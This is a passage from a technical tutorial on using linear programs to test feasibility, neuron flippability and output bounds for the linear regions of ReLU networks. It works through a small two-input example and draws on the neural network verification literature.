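# Linear programs for the linear regions of ReLU networks: testing feasibility, flipping neurons and bounding outputs

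## ReLU networks, linear regions and linear programs

A ReLU network is a neural network in which every hidden neuron applies the rectified linear unit, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. This function has two linear pieces, and a network that combines many copies of it is also piecewise linear. The network's input space divides into polyhedra (flat-sided shapes, like polygons but in any number of dimensions), and on each polyhedron the output follows one linear formula. "Linear" is used here to mean "affine", so the formula may include a constant term.

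Linear programming, which dates to the 1940s and has fast, mature software, optimizes linear formulas over polyhedra. Someone who wants a guarantee about a network, and not only good results on test inputs, can therefore get it from a linear programming solver, one polyhedron at a time. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) start in one polyhedron and solve linear programs to find its neighbors, then the neighbors' neighbors, and so on. They used this algorithm to check safety properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

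### Neurons and layers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's preactivation, written z:

z = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + b

The neuron then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive if z is zero or negative.

A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. The first layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. The layers before the last one are the hidden layers. The last layer produces the network's output, and in the networks considered here it computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and everything below concerns a trained network, in which they are fixed.

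Stacking layers would be pointless without a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so a network of any depth with no nonlinear function is equivalent to a linear regression model, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden layers of two neurons and a single output y. With h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) and so on, the network is:

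- first layer: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- second layer: z3 = h1 + h2 − 1 and z4 = h1 − h2 − 1/2
- output: y = h3 − h4

Take the input x = (0.8, 0.5).

| Neuron | Preactivation z | Output h | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 1.3 | active |
| 2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 | active |
| 3 | 1.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 | active |
| 4 | 1.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | active |

The output is y = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

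Swapping the two inputs gives x = (0.5, 0.8). Neuron 1 still computes 1.3, but neuron 2 computes −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second layer has z3 = 0.3 and z4 = 0.8, and the output is −0.5.

### Fixing the activation pattern makes the network linear

The activation pattern of an input lists the state of each hidden neuron, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The input (0.8, 0.5) has the pattern 1111, and (0.5, 0.8) has the pattern 1011.

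Suppose we know that an input has the pattern 1111, but not which input it is. Then every ReLU passes its number on unchanged, and we can cross all of them out. That leaves h1 + h2 = 2·x1 and h1 − h2 = 2·x2, so z3 = 2·x1 − 1 and z4 = 2·x2 − 1/2, and the output is

y = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2.

At (0.8, 0.5) this gives 0.1, as before. For the pattern 1011 we replace h2 by 0 and remove the other three ReLUs. Then z3 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1/2. Their difference is y = −1/2, so every input with this pattern produces the same output.

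The same works for any ReLU network. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0, and what remains is a chain of weighted sums. In matrix form, let W1, …, WL be the weight matrices of the L layers, and let D1, …, D(L−1) be diagonal matrices that carry the ones and zeros of the pattern. Huchette and colleagues write the resulting formula as Tx + t, where the matrix T is the product

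T = WL · D(L−1) · W(L−1) · … · D1 · W1

and the vector t collects the biases in the same way. For the pattern 1111 in the running example, T is the row (2, −2) and t is −1/2. For 1011, T is (0, 0) and t is again −1/2.

By the same argument, the preactivations inside the network are also linear in the input. Each neuron's being active or inactive is therefore a linear inequality on the input, and the inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron. A network with four hidden neurons has 2^4 = 16 conceivable patterns, but some of them may not occur for any input.

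### What counts as a linear region

In what follows, a linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Huchette and colleagues use the same definition, but others are also common. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six in common use, no two of them equivalent. Two are based on activation patterns. The first is the definition used here, which they call an activation region, and the second also requires the set to be full-dimensional (in the plane, it must have some area and not be just a line or a point). The other four depend only on the function that the network computes. They define regions as the largest sets on which this function is linear, and they differ on whether such a set has to be convex, connected, open or closed.

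The two approaches come apart because different patterns can lead to the same formula. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, keep separate words for the two things and note that one linear region, in their sense, may comprise several activation regions. This already happens in the running example:

| Input | Pattern | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | 0000 | 0 |
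| (0.1, 0.2) | 1000 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1100 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0100 | 0 |

Neurons 3 and 4 are inactive in all four patterns, so y is 0 whatever the first layer does. The four regions meet at the origin. They have different activation patterns, but the function is a single flat piece across them.

The merged piece isn't convex. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) both belong to it, but their midpoint (0.25, 0.375), where the output is −0.125, does not. The feasible set of a linear program is always convex, so no single linear program can have this piece as its feasible set. Each of the four activation regions is convex and avoids this problem, which is the reason for the usage adopted here. The disadvantage is that two neighboring regions may have the same formula.

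Region counts from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may define regions differently. Stargalla and colleagues show that, of the six definitions, activation regions always give the highest count or tie for it. In one of their examples, a network with eight activation patterns computes a function with three linear pieces. They also list errors that came from mixing definitions. One is in a 2022 algorithm by Yuan Wang, which merges activation regions to build regions of another type but does not always produce that type.

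A smaller disagreement is over how to classify a neuron whose preactivation is exactly zero. Vincent and Schwager count it as inactive, as does the definition above. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, count it as active. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both, and Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give it a third sign. Since ReLU(0) = 0, the convention doesn't change the output and affects only which region a point on a shared boundary belongs to.

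### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of choosing numbers (the variables) to minimize or maximize a linear function of them (the objective) while satisfying a list of linear inequalities or equations (the constraints).

Goemans (2010), in *Lecture Notes for Linear Programming*, starts with a diet. There are two grains, at $0.60 and $0.35 a kilogram, and a person needs certain daily amounts of starch, protein and vitamins. Let a and b be the kilograms of each grain eaten per day. The cheapest adequate diet is the solution of:

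- minimize 0.6a + 0.35b
- subject to 5a + 7b ≥ 8 (starch), 4a + 2b ≥ 15 (protein), 2a + b ≥ 3 (vitamins), a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

A pair (a, b) that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and the feasible pairs together form a polyhedron. The optimum here is 3.75 kilograms of the first grain and none of the second, for $2.25 a day. (The vitamin constraint turns out not to matter. Any diet with enough protein has more than enough vitamins.)

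Every linear program has exactly one of three outcomes, a fact that UBC's *Math 340 Linear Programming Theorems* lists as the fundamental theorem of the subject:

- It has an optimum, as the diet problem does.
- It is infeasible, which means that no choice of the variables satisfies all the constraints. This happens if we add the rule that the person eats at most 3 kilograms a day, because 3 kilograms supply at most 12 units of protein and the diet needs 15.
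- It is unbounded, which means that feasible choices exist and the objective can improve forever. This happens if we maximize the cost instead, since nothing in the original constraints stops the person from buying more grain.

If a network's inputs lie in a box, the linear program can't be unbounded, because the inputs and everything the network computes from them are bounded. A solver then returns either an optimum or a report of infeasibility. Infeasibility is often the more interesting result, and we can also leave out the objective and check only whether a feasible point exists.

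The simplex method starts at a corner of the feasible polyhedron and moves along edges to other corners, never to a worse one, until no edge leads to an improvement. Interior-point methods approach the optimum through the inside of the polyhedron. According to HiGHS's *Solvers* page, the HiGHS package contains both kinds and chooses one automatically unless the user specifies otherwise.

### What verification asks

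Neural network verification is the problem of determining whether any input in a given set can make a network misbehave. Elsaleh and colleagues define misbehavior by a set of undesired outputs. The verifier must either find an input in the given set whose output is undesired, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. Sampling cannot provide that proof, no matter how many inputs are tested. A verification method is exact, or complete, if it always finds a counterexample or proves there is none, given enough time.

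The standard example is robustness. If the brightness of every pixel in an image of a handwritten 7 can vary by up to some small amount ε, the possible images form a box around the original, with one dimension per pixel. A network that classifies the original correctly is robust at this image if no input in the box changes the predicted class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem of this kind, with one digit image and one value of ε, to explain what an instance is in this yearly contest of verification tools. The competition specifies each property by describing its counterexamples, which for robustness are inputs in the box that the network assigns to any other class.

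We can ask the same question of the running example if we treat y > 0 as one class and y ≤ 0 as the other. The input (0.8, 0.5) has y = 0.1, so it is in the first class. If each input may vary by up to 0.02, all four neurons stay active and the formula y = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2 holds over the whole box. The smallest value is y = 0.02, at the corner (0.78, 0.52), so the class never changes. Counterexamples first appear when the allowed variation reaches 0.025. At 0.03, for instance, the corner (0.77, 0.53) gives y = −0.02.

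This was easy because the box lay inside one linear region. Usually some neurons are active in one part of the box and inactive in another, and researchers call these neurons unstable. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, the network becomes a single linear formula over the box again once we fix the state of every unstable neuron, but there may be a great many ways to fix them. Each way picks out one region, and three questions about such a region have answers that linear programming can compute:

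1. Does the region contain any input from the input set?
2. Can an input cross the region's boundary at a place where one given neuron, and no other, changes its state?
3. How small and how large does the output get on the region?

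## Writing a region as inequalities and testing whether it is empty

A linear programming solver takes the region as a list of linear inequalities in the input x. The activation pattern gives one inequality for each hidden neuron. To write it out, we need the neuron's preactivation as a formula in x, and we can find these formulas one layer at a time.

### One inequality per neuron

The first layer's preactivations are W1·x + c1, where c1 is the vector of the layer's biases. To get from one layer to the next, we multiply by the diagonal matrix of the pattern's ones and zeros, which masks the inactive neurons (it replaces their formulas by zero). Then we apply the next layer's weights and add its biases. If we write the preactivations of layer k as Ak·x + dk, the rule is:

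- A1 = W1 and d1 = c1
- Ak = Wk · D(k−1) · A(k−1)
- dk = Wk · D(k−1) · d(k−1) + ck

*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) uses this recursion to convert deep networks into equivalent ones with three hidden layers.

Each hidden neuron i now has a row of coefficients a_i (its row of the matrix) and a constant b_i (its entry of the vector), with z_i = a_i·x + b_i everywhere on the region. Let s_i be +1 if neuron i is on in the pattern and −1 if it is off. The region is the set of inputs with

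g_i(x) = s_i(a_i·x + b_i) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i.

(An active neuron really needs z > 0. Linear programs have no strict inequalities, so ≥ has to stand in for >, which matters only where z is exactly 0.)

For the pattern 1111 in the running example, D1 masks nothing. The second layer's matrix is W2·W1, which has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the four inequalities are:

- neuron 1: x1 + x2 ≥ 0
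- neuron 2: x1 − x2 ≥ 0
- neuron 3: 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0
- neuron 4: 2·x2 − 1/2 ≥ 0

Inside the box, they leave a quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) and (1, 1/4). Neuron 1's inequality is redundant, because x1 ≥ 1/2 and x2 ≥ 1/4 already make x1 + x2 positive. The recipe always produces one inequality per hidden neuron, but Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, note that a region typically needs fewer.

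The pattern masks the neurons of earlier layers when written as ones and zeros, and sets the direction of each inequality when written as plus and minus signs. Ponomarchuk and colleagues keep a separate matrix for each purpose. In a neuron's own inequality, its state affects only the sign s_i, not a_i or b_i, so 1111 and 1110 have the same four formulas and differ only in the direction of the last inequality. Switching off neuron 2, which changes 1111 to 1011, reverses the second inequality and also gives neurons 3 and 4 new formulas.

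The earlier layers' biases are easy to omit when deriving a later layer's inequalities. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, work through a network of the same shape as the running example. The constants in their second-layer inequalities omit the first layer's biases. With the weights and biases they list, −20x + 11y ≤ −4 should be −20x + 11y ≤ −11. Anyone who tests code against that example should expect a mismatch.

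If we have an input from the region, we can skip the matrix products. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, take a_i to be the gradient of z_i at that input and choose b_i so that the formula gives the right value there. For instance, at (0.8, 0.5), z3 = 0.6 and its gradient is (2, 0), so b3 = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

The derivation also covers skip connections, convolutions and batch normalization. A skip connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later layer's input, so we add the masked formulas before multiplying by the weights. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AffineLens* that a convolution is a linear map with many zero weights, and that batch normalization (a rescaling step) is affine once training has ended.

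### Adding the input set

The neurons' inequalities describe the region in the whole input space, so it may be unbounded. In the running example, the region of 0000 is the set of inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, an unbounded wedge that opens to the left. Ponomarchuk and colleagues observe that if a network has fewer neurons than inputs, all its regions are unbounded. They study unbounded regions because ReLU classifiers make overconfident predictions there.

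Verification concerns a particular input set, so we add that set's inequalities to the region's. A box contributes two per input, here −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Any other polyhedron would also work. The solver then searches only the part of the region inside the input set, which is always bounded if the set is a box.

### Keeping a variable for every neuron

We can also leave the substitution to the solver. In this form of the problem, every preactivation z_i and every output h_i is a variable alongside x. The layers become equations, which for the running example are

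z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = h1 + h2 − 1, z4 = h1 − h2 − 1/2,

and the pattern adds h_i = z_i and z_i ≥ 0 for each active neuron, or h_i = 0 and z_i ≤ 0 for each inactive one. The program has ten variables instead of two.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes the region in input space as the projection of this larger polyhedron, meaning the set of inputs x for which suitable values of the other variables exist. This projection is easy to compute, though projecting a polyhedron can be laborious in general. Once we fix the pattern, x determines all the other variables, so we can eliminate them by the same layer-by-layer substitution as before. The two forms therefore always give the same answer about whether a region is empty.

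They differ in size. Suppose a network takes an image of 784 pixels and has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

| | Input variables only | A variable for every neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables | 784 | 1,384 |
| Constraints from the network and pattern | 300 inequalities | 600 equations, 300 sign constraints |
| Nonzero coefficients in them | up to 235,200 | about 99,000 |

The input-space form has fewer variables, but its rows are dense, since even a neuron in the third layer usually depends on all 784 pixels. In the larger form, a third-layer neuron's equation involves only the 100 outputs of the second layer. The equations are even sparser for convolutional layers, where each neuron takes its input from a small patch. Solvers exploit sparsity, so the form with more variables isn't necessarily slower.

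The larger form is also easier to edit. If neuron 2 changes from on to off, we replace h2 = z2 and z2 ≥ 0 with h2 = 0 and z2 ≤ 0, and everything else stays the same. In the input-space form, we have to recompute the rows of all later layers. The larger form therefore suits verifiers that decide one neuron's state at a time and leave others open. The input-space form suits networks with few inputs and methods that always work with complete patterns, such as those of Vincent and Schwager and of Villani and Schoots.

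### The feasibility program

The first of the three questions is now a linear program without an objective, called the feasibility LP. Solving it either finds an x in the input set with g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i or shows that there is none.

The simplex method has to start from a feasible corner, and finding one is a task of its own, known as phase one. One version of it adds a single variable t:

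- minimize t
- subject to g_i(x) + t ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i, x in the input set, and t ≥ 0

This program always has a feasible point, since we can take any x in the input set and make t large enough. For the pattern 1111 we could start at the origin with t = 1, since the worst violation there is 2·x1 − 1 = −1. The solver then minimizes t. If t reaches 0, the corresponding x lies in the region. If the minimum is positive, the region is empty, and the minimum is how much we would have to relax the inequalities for some input to satisfy them.

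When we read a pattern off an actual input, we don't need the feasibility LP, because the region contains at least that input. For example, 1111 is feasible because (0.8, 0.5) has this pattern. We need the LP for patterns that come from other sources. Villani and Schoots try combinations of on and off states. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from the pattern of a real input, change one entry at a time to look for neighboring regions, and solve a phase-one problem for each new pattern. Other verifiers split the problem into two cases by fixing a neuron on in one and off in the other, and either case may be empty.

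A guessed pattern is usually infeasible. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Of its 2^20 (about a million) conceivable patterns, only 91 occur when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. For a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, they found 41 regions out of 32,768 conceivable patterns. They expect conflicting inequalities to be common whenever neurons greatly outnumber inputs.

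### How to prove that a region is empty

A feasible point proves that the region is nonempty, since anyone can run it through the network and check its activation pattern. It is less obvious how to check that a region is empty, because the solver then reports only "infeasible", but emptiness also has a short proof.

Consider the pattern 1010, in which neurons 1 and 3 are on and neurons 2 and 4 are off. Masking neuron 2 leaves z3 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1/2, so the inequalities are:

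- neuron 1: x1 + x2 ≥ 0
- neuron 2: −x1 + x2 ≥ 0
- neuron 3: x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0
- neuron 4: −x1 − x2 + 1/2 ≥ 0

The inequality for neuron 3 requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1, and the one for neuron 4 requires it to be at most 1/2. If we add the two inequalities, x1 and x2 cancel and we get −1/2 ≥ 0. An input that satisfied both would also satisfy their sum, so no such input exists.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that this always works. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by some number that is zero or positive, add them up, and get a contradiction of the form "negative number ≥ 0". In symbols, for inequalities g_i(x) = s_i(a_i·x + b_i) ≥ 0, there are multipliers y_i ≥ 0 with

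Σ y_i·s_i·a_i = 0 and Σ y_i·s_i·b_i < 0.

The sums also run over the inequalities of the input set, written in the same way. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) states a classical version of the lemma, in which either a solution or a certificate exists, but not both. The argument just given for 1010 shows why they cannot both exist, so the main content of the lemma is that one of them always does.

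The multipliers together form a Farkas certificate. Gokavarapu's procedure checks that no multiplier is negative, that the coefficients of every variable cancel, and that the remaining constant has the wrong sign. Doing these checks in exact fractions removes the need to trust the solver, which is useful because most solvers round their numbers.

Finding the multipliers takes little extra computation, since a solver can construct them while it solves the linear program, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes. In the phase-one program for 1010, the inequalities of neurons 3 and 4 add up to −1/2 + 2t ≥ 0, so t can't go below 1/4. The point (0.25, 0.5) achieves t = 1/4, so this is the minimum. To establish that a value is the minimum, the solver needs an argument like this for why t can't go lower, and the weights in that argument are the multipliers that form the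 certificate.

The multipliers needn't all be 1, and the input set may be part of the contradiction. Suppose we ask about the pattern 1101 in a smaller box, where x1 is at most 0.2. This pattern needs x1 − x2 ≥ 0 (neuron 2) and 2·x2 − 1/2 ≥ 0 (neuron 4). Together they imply x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 1/4, which the smaller box rules out. The certificate is

1·(x1 − x2) + 1/2·(2·x2 − 1/2) + 1·(0.2 − x1) = −0.05.

Any two of these three inequalities are compatible, so the certificate has to use all three. With two inputs, a certificate never needs more than three. Gokavarapu proves that for an infeasible system in d variables, some certificate uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, however many the system has. For the image network above, that is at most 785 inequalities. If we keep a variable for every neuron, d counts those variables too, so the bound is larger.

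In that larger form most of the constraints are equations, and *PICID* (2025) gives a variant of the lemma for equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. The certificate is a combination of the equations, with multipliers of either sign. Any solution makes the combination equal to 0, but the bounds on the variables force it below 0. For 1010, we can subtract the equation for z4 from the equation for z3 to get z3 − z4 = 2·h2 − 1/2. Since neuron 2 is off, h2 is 0 and the right-hand side is −1/2. But the left-hand side can't be negative, because the pattern requires z3 ≥ 0 and z4 ≤ 0. This proof doesn't use x, so it rules out 1010 for every input, including those outside the box.

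### Ten of the sixteen patterns occur

The running example is small enough to go through every pattern. The first two entries determine the formulas for neurons 3 and 4, so it makes sense to sort by them:

| Neurons 1 and 2 | z3 | z4 | Feasible | Infeasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 2·x1 − 1 | 2·x2 − 1/2 | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1100 | none |
| 10 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 − 1/2 | 1011, 1001, 1000 | 1010 |
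| 01 | x1 − x2 − 1 | −x1 + x2 − 1/2 | 0110, 0100 | 0111, 0101 |
| 00 | −1 | −1/2 | 0000 | 0011, 0010, 0001 |

In the third row, neuron 2 is on, so x1 − x2 is at least 0 and z4 is at most −1/2. Neuron 4 therefore can't be on, which rules out 0111 and 0101. The certificate is the sum of the inequalities for neurons 2 and 4, which is again −1/2 ≥ 0.

In the last row, the first layer outputs only zeros, so the second layer's pre-activations equal its biases. Both biases are negative, so neurons 3 and 4 must be off. A pattern with either one on contains an inequality such as −1 ≥ 0, which is a contradiction by itself.

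To check that we haven't missed a pattern, we can add up the areas of the ten regions inside the box. They range from 1/32 for 1101 to 1 for 0000 and sum to 4, the area of the whole box.

Neurons with a constant preactivation need care in code. Vincent and Schwager divide every inequality by the length of a_i, which is impossible when a_i is a row of zeros, so they use a separate rule for this case. As printed, that rule omits the sign s_i and would reject a pattern that correctly marks a neuron with a constant positive preactivation as on.

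Villani and Schoots try to save work by first testing each layer on its own. If no vector of inputs to a layer could produce that layer's part of the pattern, they discard every pattern that contains that part. This would eliminate nothing in the running example. Suitable values of h1 and h2 produce each of the four combinations for neurons 3 and 4, and all six contradictions arise because the first layer can't produce those values in the required state, which can only be detected by using the inequalities of both layers together.

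### Strict inequalities and flat regions

The feasibility LP uses z ≥ 0 for an active neuron, although the definition uses z > 0. Vincent and Schwager note that this is harmless for computing outputs, because ReLU(0) = 0 and the region's linear formula still holds on its boundary. However, a point on a shared boundary then satisfies the inequalities of several patterns, which Lee and colleagues allow in their definition.

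Replacing strict inequalities with non-strict ones can also make a pattern look feasible when no input has it. If the bias of neuron 4 is changed from −1/2 to −1, neurons 3 and 4 compute the same number, x1 + x2 − 1, wherever neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. The non-strict constraints for the pattern 1010 require this number to be both ≥ 0 and ≤ 0, so the solver will find them feasible on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2), where the number is 0. But neuron 3 is inactive on this segment, so the pattern there isn't 1010. With the strict inequality for neuron 3, the inequalities for neurons 3 and 4 add up to 0 > 0, which is also a contradiction. The Imandra paper mentions this extension of the lemma, in which a certificate that uses a strict inequality may sum to exactly 0.

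Some real patterns have flat regions too. If two neurons in the first layer compute x1 and −x1, both are inactive only where x1 = 0. The input (0, 0.3) has this pattern, but the pattern's region is a line with no area.

Stargalla and colleagues list two pattern-based definitions, only one of which counts flat regions. Wei and colleagues count only full-dimensional regions. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026), which concerns networks without biases, likewise singles out the patterns that occur in the interior of a full-dimensional cell. The choice doesn't affect the computed outputs, because a flat region lies on the boundary of full-dimensional ones and the network is continuous, so the formulas for the full-dimensional regions also give the right output on the flat one. A program that counts regions or moves from one to the next does have to distinguish flat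 regions from full-dimensional ones.

Flat regions require a coincidence among the weights, but some applications produce such coincidences systematically. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles at a resting point. Such a network must output zero at that point and positive numbers everywhere else around it. A piecewise linear function can only do this if the point is a corner of its regions, so many switching surfaces usually meet there.

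### The largest ball in a region

We can tell whether a region has an interior by looking for the largest ball that fits inside it. In the plane, the ball is a disc.

If the center is given, finding the radius doesn't take a linear program. The distance from a point x to the surface where neuron i switches is |z_i| divided by ‖a_i‖, the length of the vector a_i, and the radius is the smallest of these distances. Lee and colleagues use this formula to find how far an input can move before the network's gradient might change. At (0.8, 0.5) in the running example, the closest switching surface is neuron 2's, at a distance of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. The side of the box at x1 = 1 is slightly closer, at 0.2.

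If we only have a pattern, the center becomes a variable as well. A ball with center x and radius r lies on the correct side of neuron i's surface exactly when g_i(x) is at least r·‖a_i‖. Since a_i is fixed, this is still a linear inequality, and we get a linear program with one more variable than there are inputs:

- maximize r
- subject to g_i(x) ≥ r·‖a_i‖ for every hidden neuron i, and the same for each inequality of the input set

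Its solution is also known as the Chebyshev center of the region. For the pattern 1111, the constraints are:

- neuron 1: x1 + x2 ≥ √2·r
- neuron 2: x1 − x2 ≥ √2·r
- neuron 3: 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 2r
- neuron 4: 2·x2 − 1/2 ≥ 2r
- box: x1 and x2 between −1 + r and 1 − r

The largest disc that fits in the region touches the surfaces of neurons 2 and 4 and the side x1 = 1. Setting those three constraints to equality gives x1 = 1 − r, x2 = 1/4 + r and x1 − x2 = √2·r. Substituting the first two into the third gives 3/4 − 2r = √2·r, so r = 0.75/(2 + √2), or about 0.22, and the center is about (0.78, 0.47).

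If we allow r to be negative, we can usually test for emptiness with the same program. A positive maximum means the region has an interior, zero means it is flat, and a negative maximum means it is empty. For 1010 the maximum is about −0.18, and with the earlier change to the bias it is exactly 0. Rows of zeros are an exception, because r drops out of their inequalities. If such a row has a negative constant after we apply the sign, the program is infeasible, as for 0010. If the constant is 0, the inequality holds with z = 0 everywhere, so a neuron that the pattern marks as on is actually inactive, even if the ball has a positive radius. These rows therefore need a separate check.

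Wei and colleagues use the center of the ball as each region's representative point, since it is away from the boundary and its activation pattern is unambiguous. Yarbrough and colleagues solve the program each time they cross into a possible new region, starting from the previous region's solution to save time. They discard the candidate if the radius is at most a small threshold ε. This removes flat and empty regions with a single comparison, but it also removes any real region that is thin enough. For example, the region of 1101 is a small triangle whose largest disc has a radius of about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.1 would delete it.

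## Testing whether one neuron can be flipped

In the running example, the region of 1111 is a quadrilateral. Neurons 2, 3 and 4 each switch along one of its edges, and the fourth edge is the side of the box at x1 = 1. Crossing neuron 2's edge turns off only neuron 2 and leads to the region of 1011. Neuron 1 has no edge, so no input can leave the region by switching it.

With more than two inputs, the counterpart of an edge is a facet, a flat piece of the region's boundary whose dimension is one less than that of the input space. The inputs where a neuron's preactivation is 0 form its switching surface. A neuron is flippable in a region if its switching surface contains a facet of that region, because crossing that facet changes the neuron's state. From a list of flippable neurons, we can identify the neighboring regions and the inequalities needed to define the current region, since a neuron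 without a facet contributes a redundant inequality.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can this neuron change state?" might mean any of these:

- Facet: does the neuron's switching surface contain a facet of this region?
- Changed pattern: if we change the neuron's entry in the pattern and keep the rest, does any input have the new pattern?
- Instability: does the neuron take both states somewhere in the input set?

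An unstable neuron is not always flippable. Neuron 1 is unstable because its preactivation x1 + x2 takes both signs in the box. But it has no facet in the region of 1111, and flipping it there would give 0111, one of the six infeasible patterns.

To separate the facet question from the changed-pattern question, take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, and with

z1 = x, z2 = x + 2, z3 = 2·h1 − h2 + 3/2.

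Neuron 2 is always on, so z3 = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 1/2, which is |x| − 1/2. Going from left to right, the patterns are:

| Inputs | Pattern |
| --- | --- |
| −1 ≤ x < −1/2 | 011 |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 010 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1/2 | 110 |
| 1/2 < x ≤ 1 | 111 |

The patterns 111 and 011 differ only in neuron 1, and both occur, but their regions are at opposite ends of the interval. As x decreases from 1, neuron 3 switches first, at x = 1/2. Neuron 1 is therefore not flippable in the region of 111, even though 011 occurs.

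This gap can only occur if there is a later hidden layer. Changing the entry of a neuron in the last hidden layer reverses that neuron's inequality and leaves the others unchanged, so the old and new regions are two parts of one convex set, separated by a hyperplane. If both parts have an interior, they meet along a facet.

Gaines and Bi conflate the two questions at one point. They describe the graph that links each region to its neighbors as linking any two patterns that differ in one element, which would make 011 and 111 neighbors. Elsewhere they correctly note that flipping an entry may lead to a region that isn't a neighbor, or to no region at all. Their algorithm tests for facets, so the slip doesn't affect it.

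If the answer to the facet question is yes, so are the answers to the other two, as long as no other neuron switches on the same facet. A stable neuron can't be flipped in any region of the input set. To save work, Xu and colleagues therefore check which switching surfaces cut through the box before they start flipping, and ignore the rest.

Programs usually decide stability from bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) calls a neuron stably active if a lower bound on its preactivation over the whole input domain is positive, and stably inactive if an upper bound is negative. If the bounds are loose, this test misses some stable neurons, but it never labels an unstable neuron as stable.

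### The flip LP

As before, write the region as g_j(x) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron j, together with the inequalities of the input set. To test neuron i, we take its own inequality out of the constraints and make it the objective:

- minimize g_i(x)
- subject to g_j(x) ≥ 0 for every other hidden neuron j, and x in the input set

This is the flip LP. If the minimum is below 0, the neuron is flippable. If it is above 0, the other inequalities already force g_i to be positive, and the neuron is not flippable. (A minimum of exactly 0 needs more care and comes up below.)

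For the region of 1111, the four programs give:

| Neuron | g_i | Minimum | Where | Flippable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x1 + x2 | 3/4 | (1/2, 1/4) | no |
| 2 | x1 − x2 | −1/2 | (1/2, 1) | yes |
| 3 | 2·x1 − 1 | −1/2 | (1/4, 1/4) | yes |
| 4 | 2·x2 − 1/2 | −5/2 | (1, −1) | yes |

A negative minimum guarantees a facet, even if the point q that the LP finds is far from the region. This point violates neuron i's inequality and satisfies the others. Along the segment from a point p in the region's interior to q, g_i falls from positive to negative, so it is 0 at some point r. All the other functions are positive at p and at least 0 at q, so they are still positive at r. A small piece of neuron i's surface around r therefore satisfies every inequality of the region, and this piece belongs to a facet.

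For neuron 2, the segment from p = (0.8, 0.5) to q = (1/2, 1) crosses the line x1 = x2 at r = (0.6875, 0.6875), where z1 = 1.375, z3 = 0.375 and z4 = 0.875 are all positive. The point r lies on the edge from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1).

Neuron i is also the only neuron that switches at r. The other neurons' preactivations are continuous and nonzero at r, so those neurons keep their states for a short distance beyond r.

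The region must have an interior before we run the flip LP, because we need the interior point p. If the region is empty, the result can be meaningless. For example, the pattern 1010 is infeasible, but minimizing neuron 3's function x1 + x2 − 1 subject to the other inequalities of 1010 gives −1, which makes the neuron look flippable. We should therefore check a guessed pattern with the feasibility LP or the largest-ball program first.

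Both answers have short proofs. For a flippable neuron, the proof is the points p and q. For neuron 1, it is the identity

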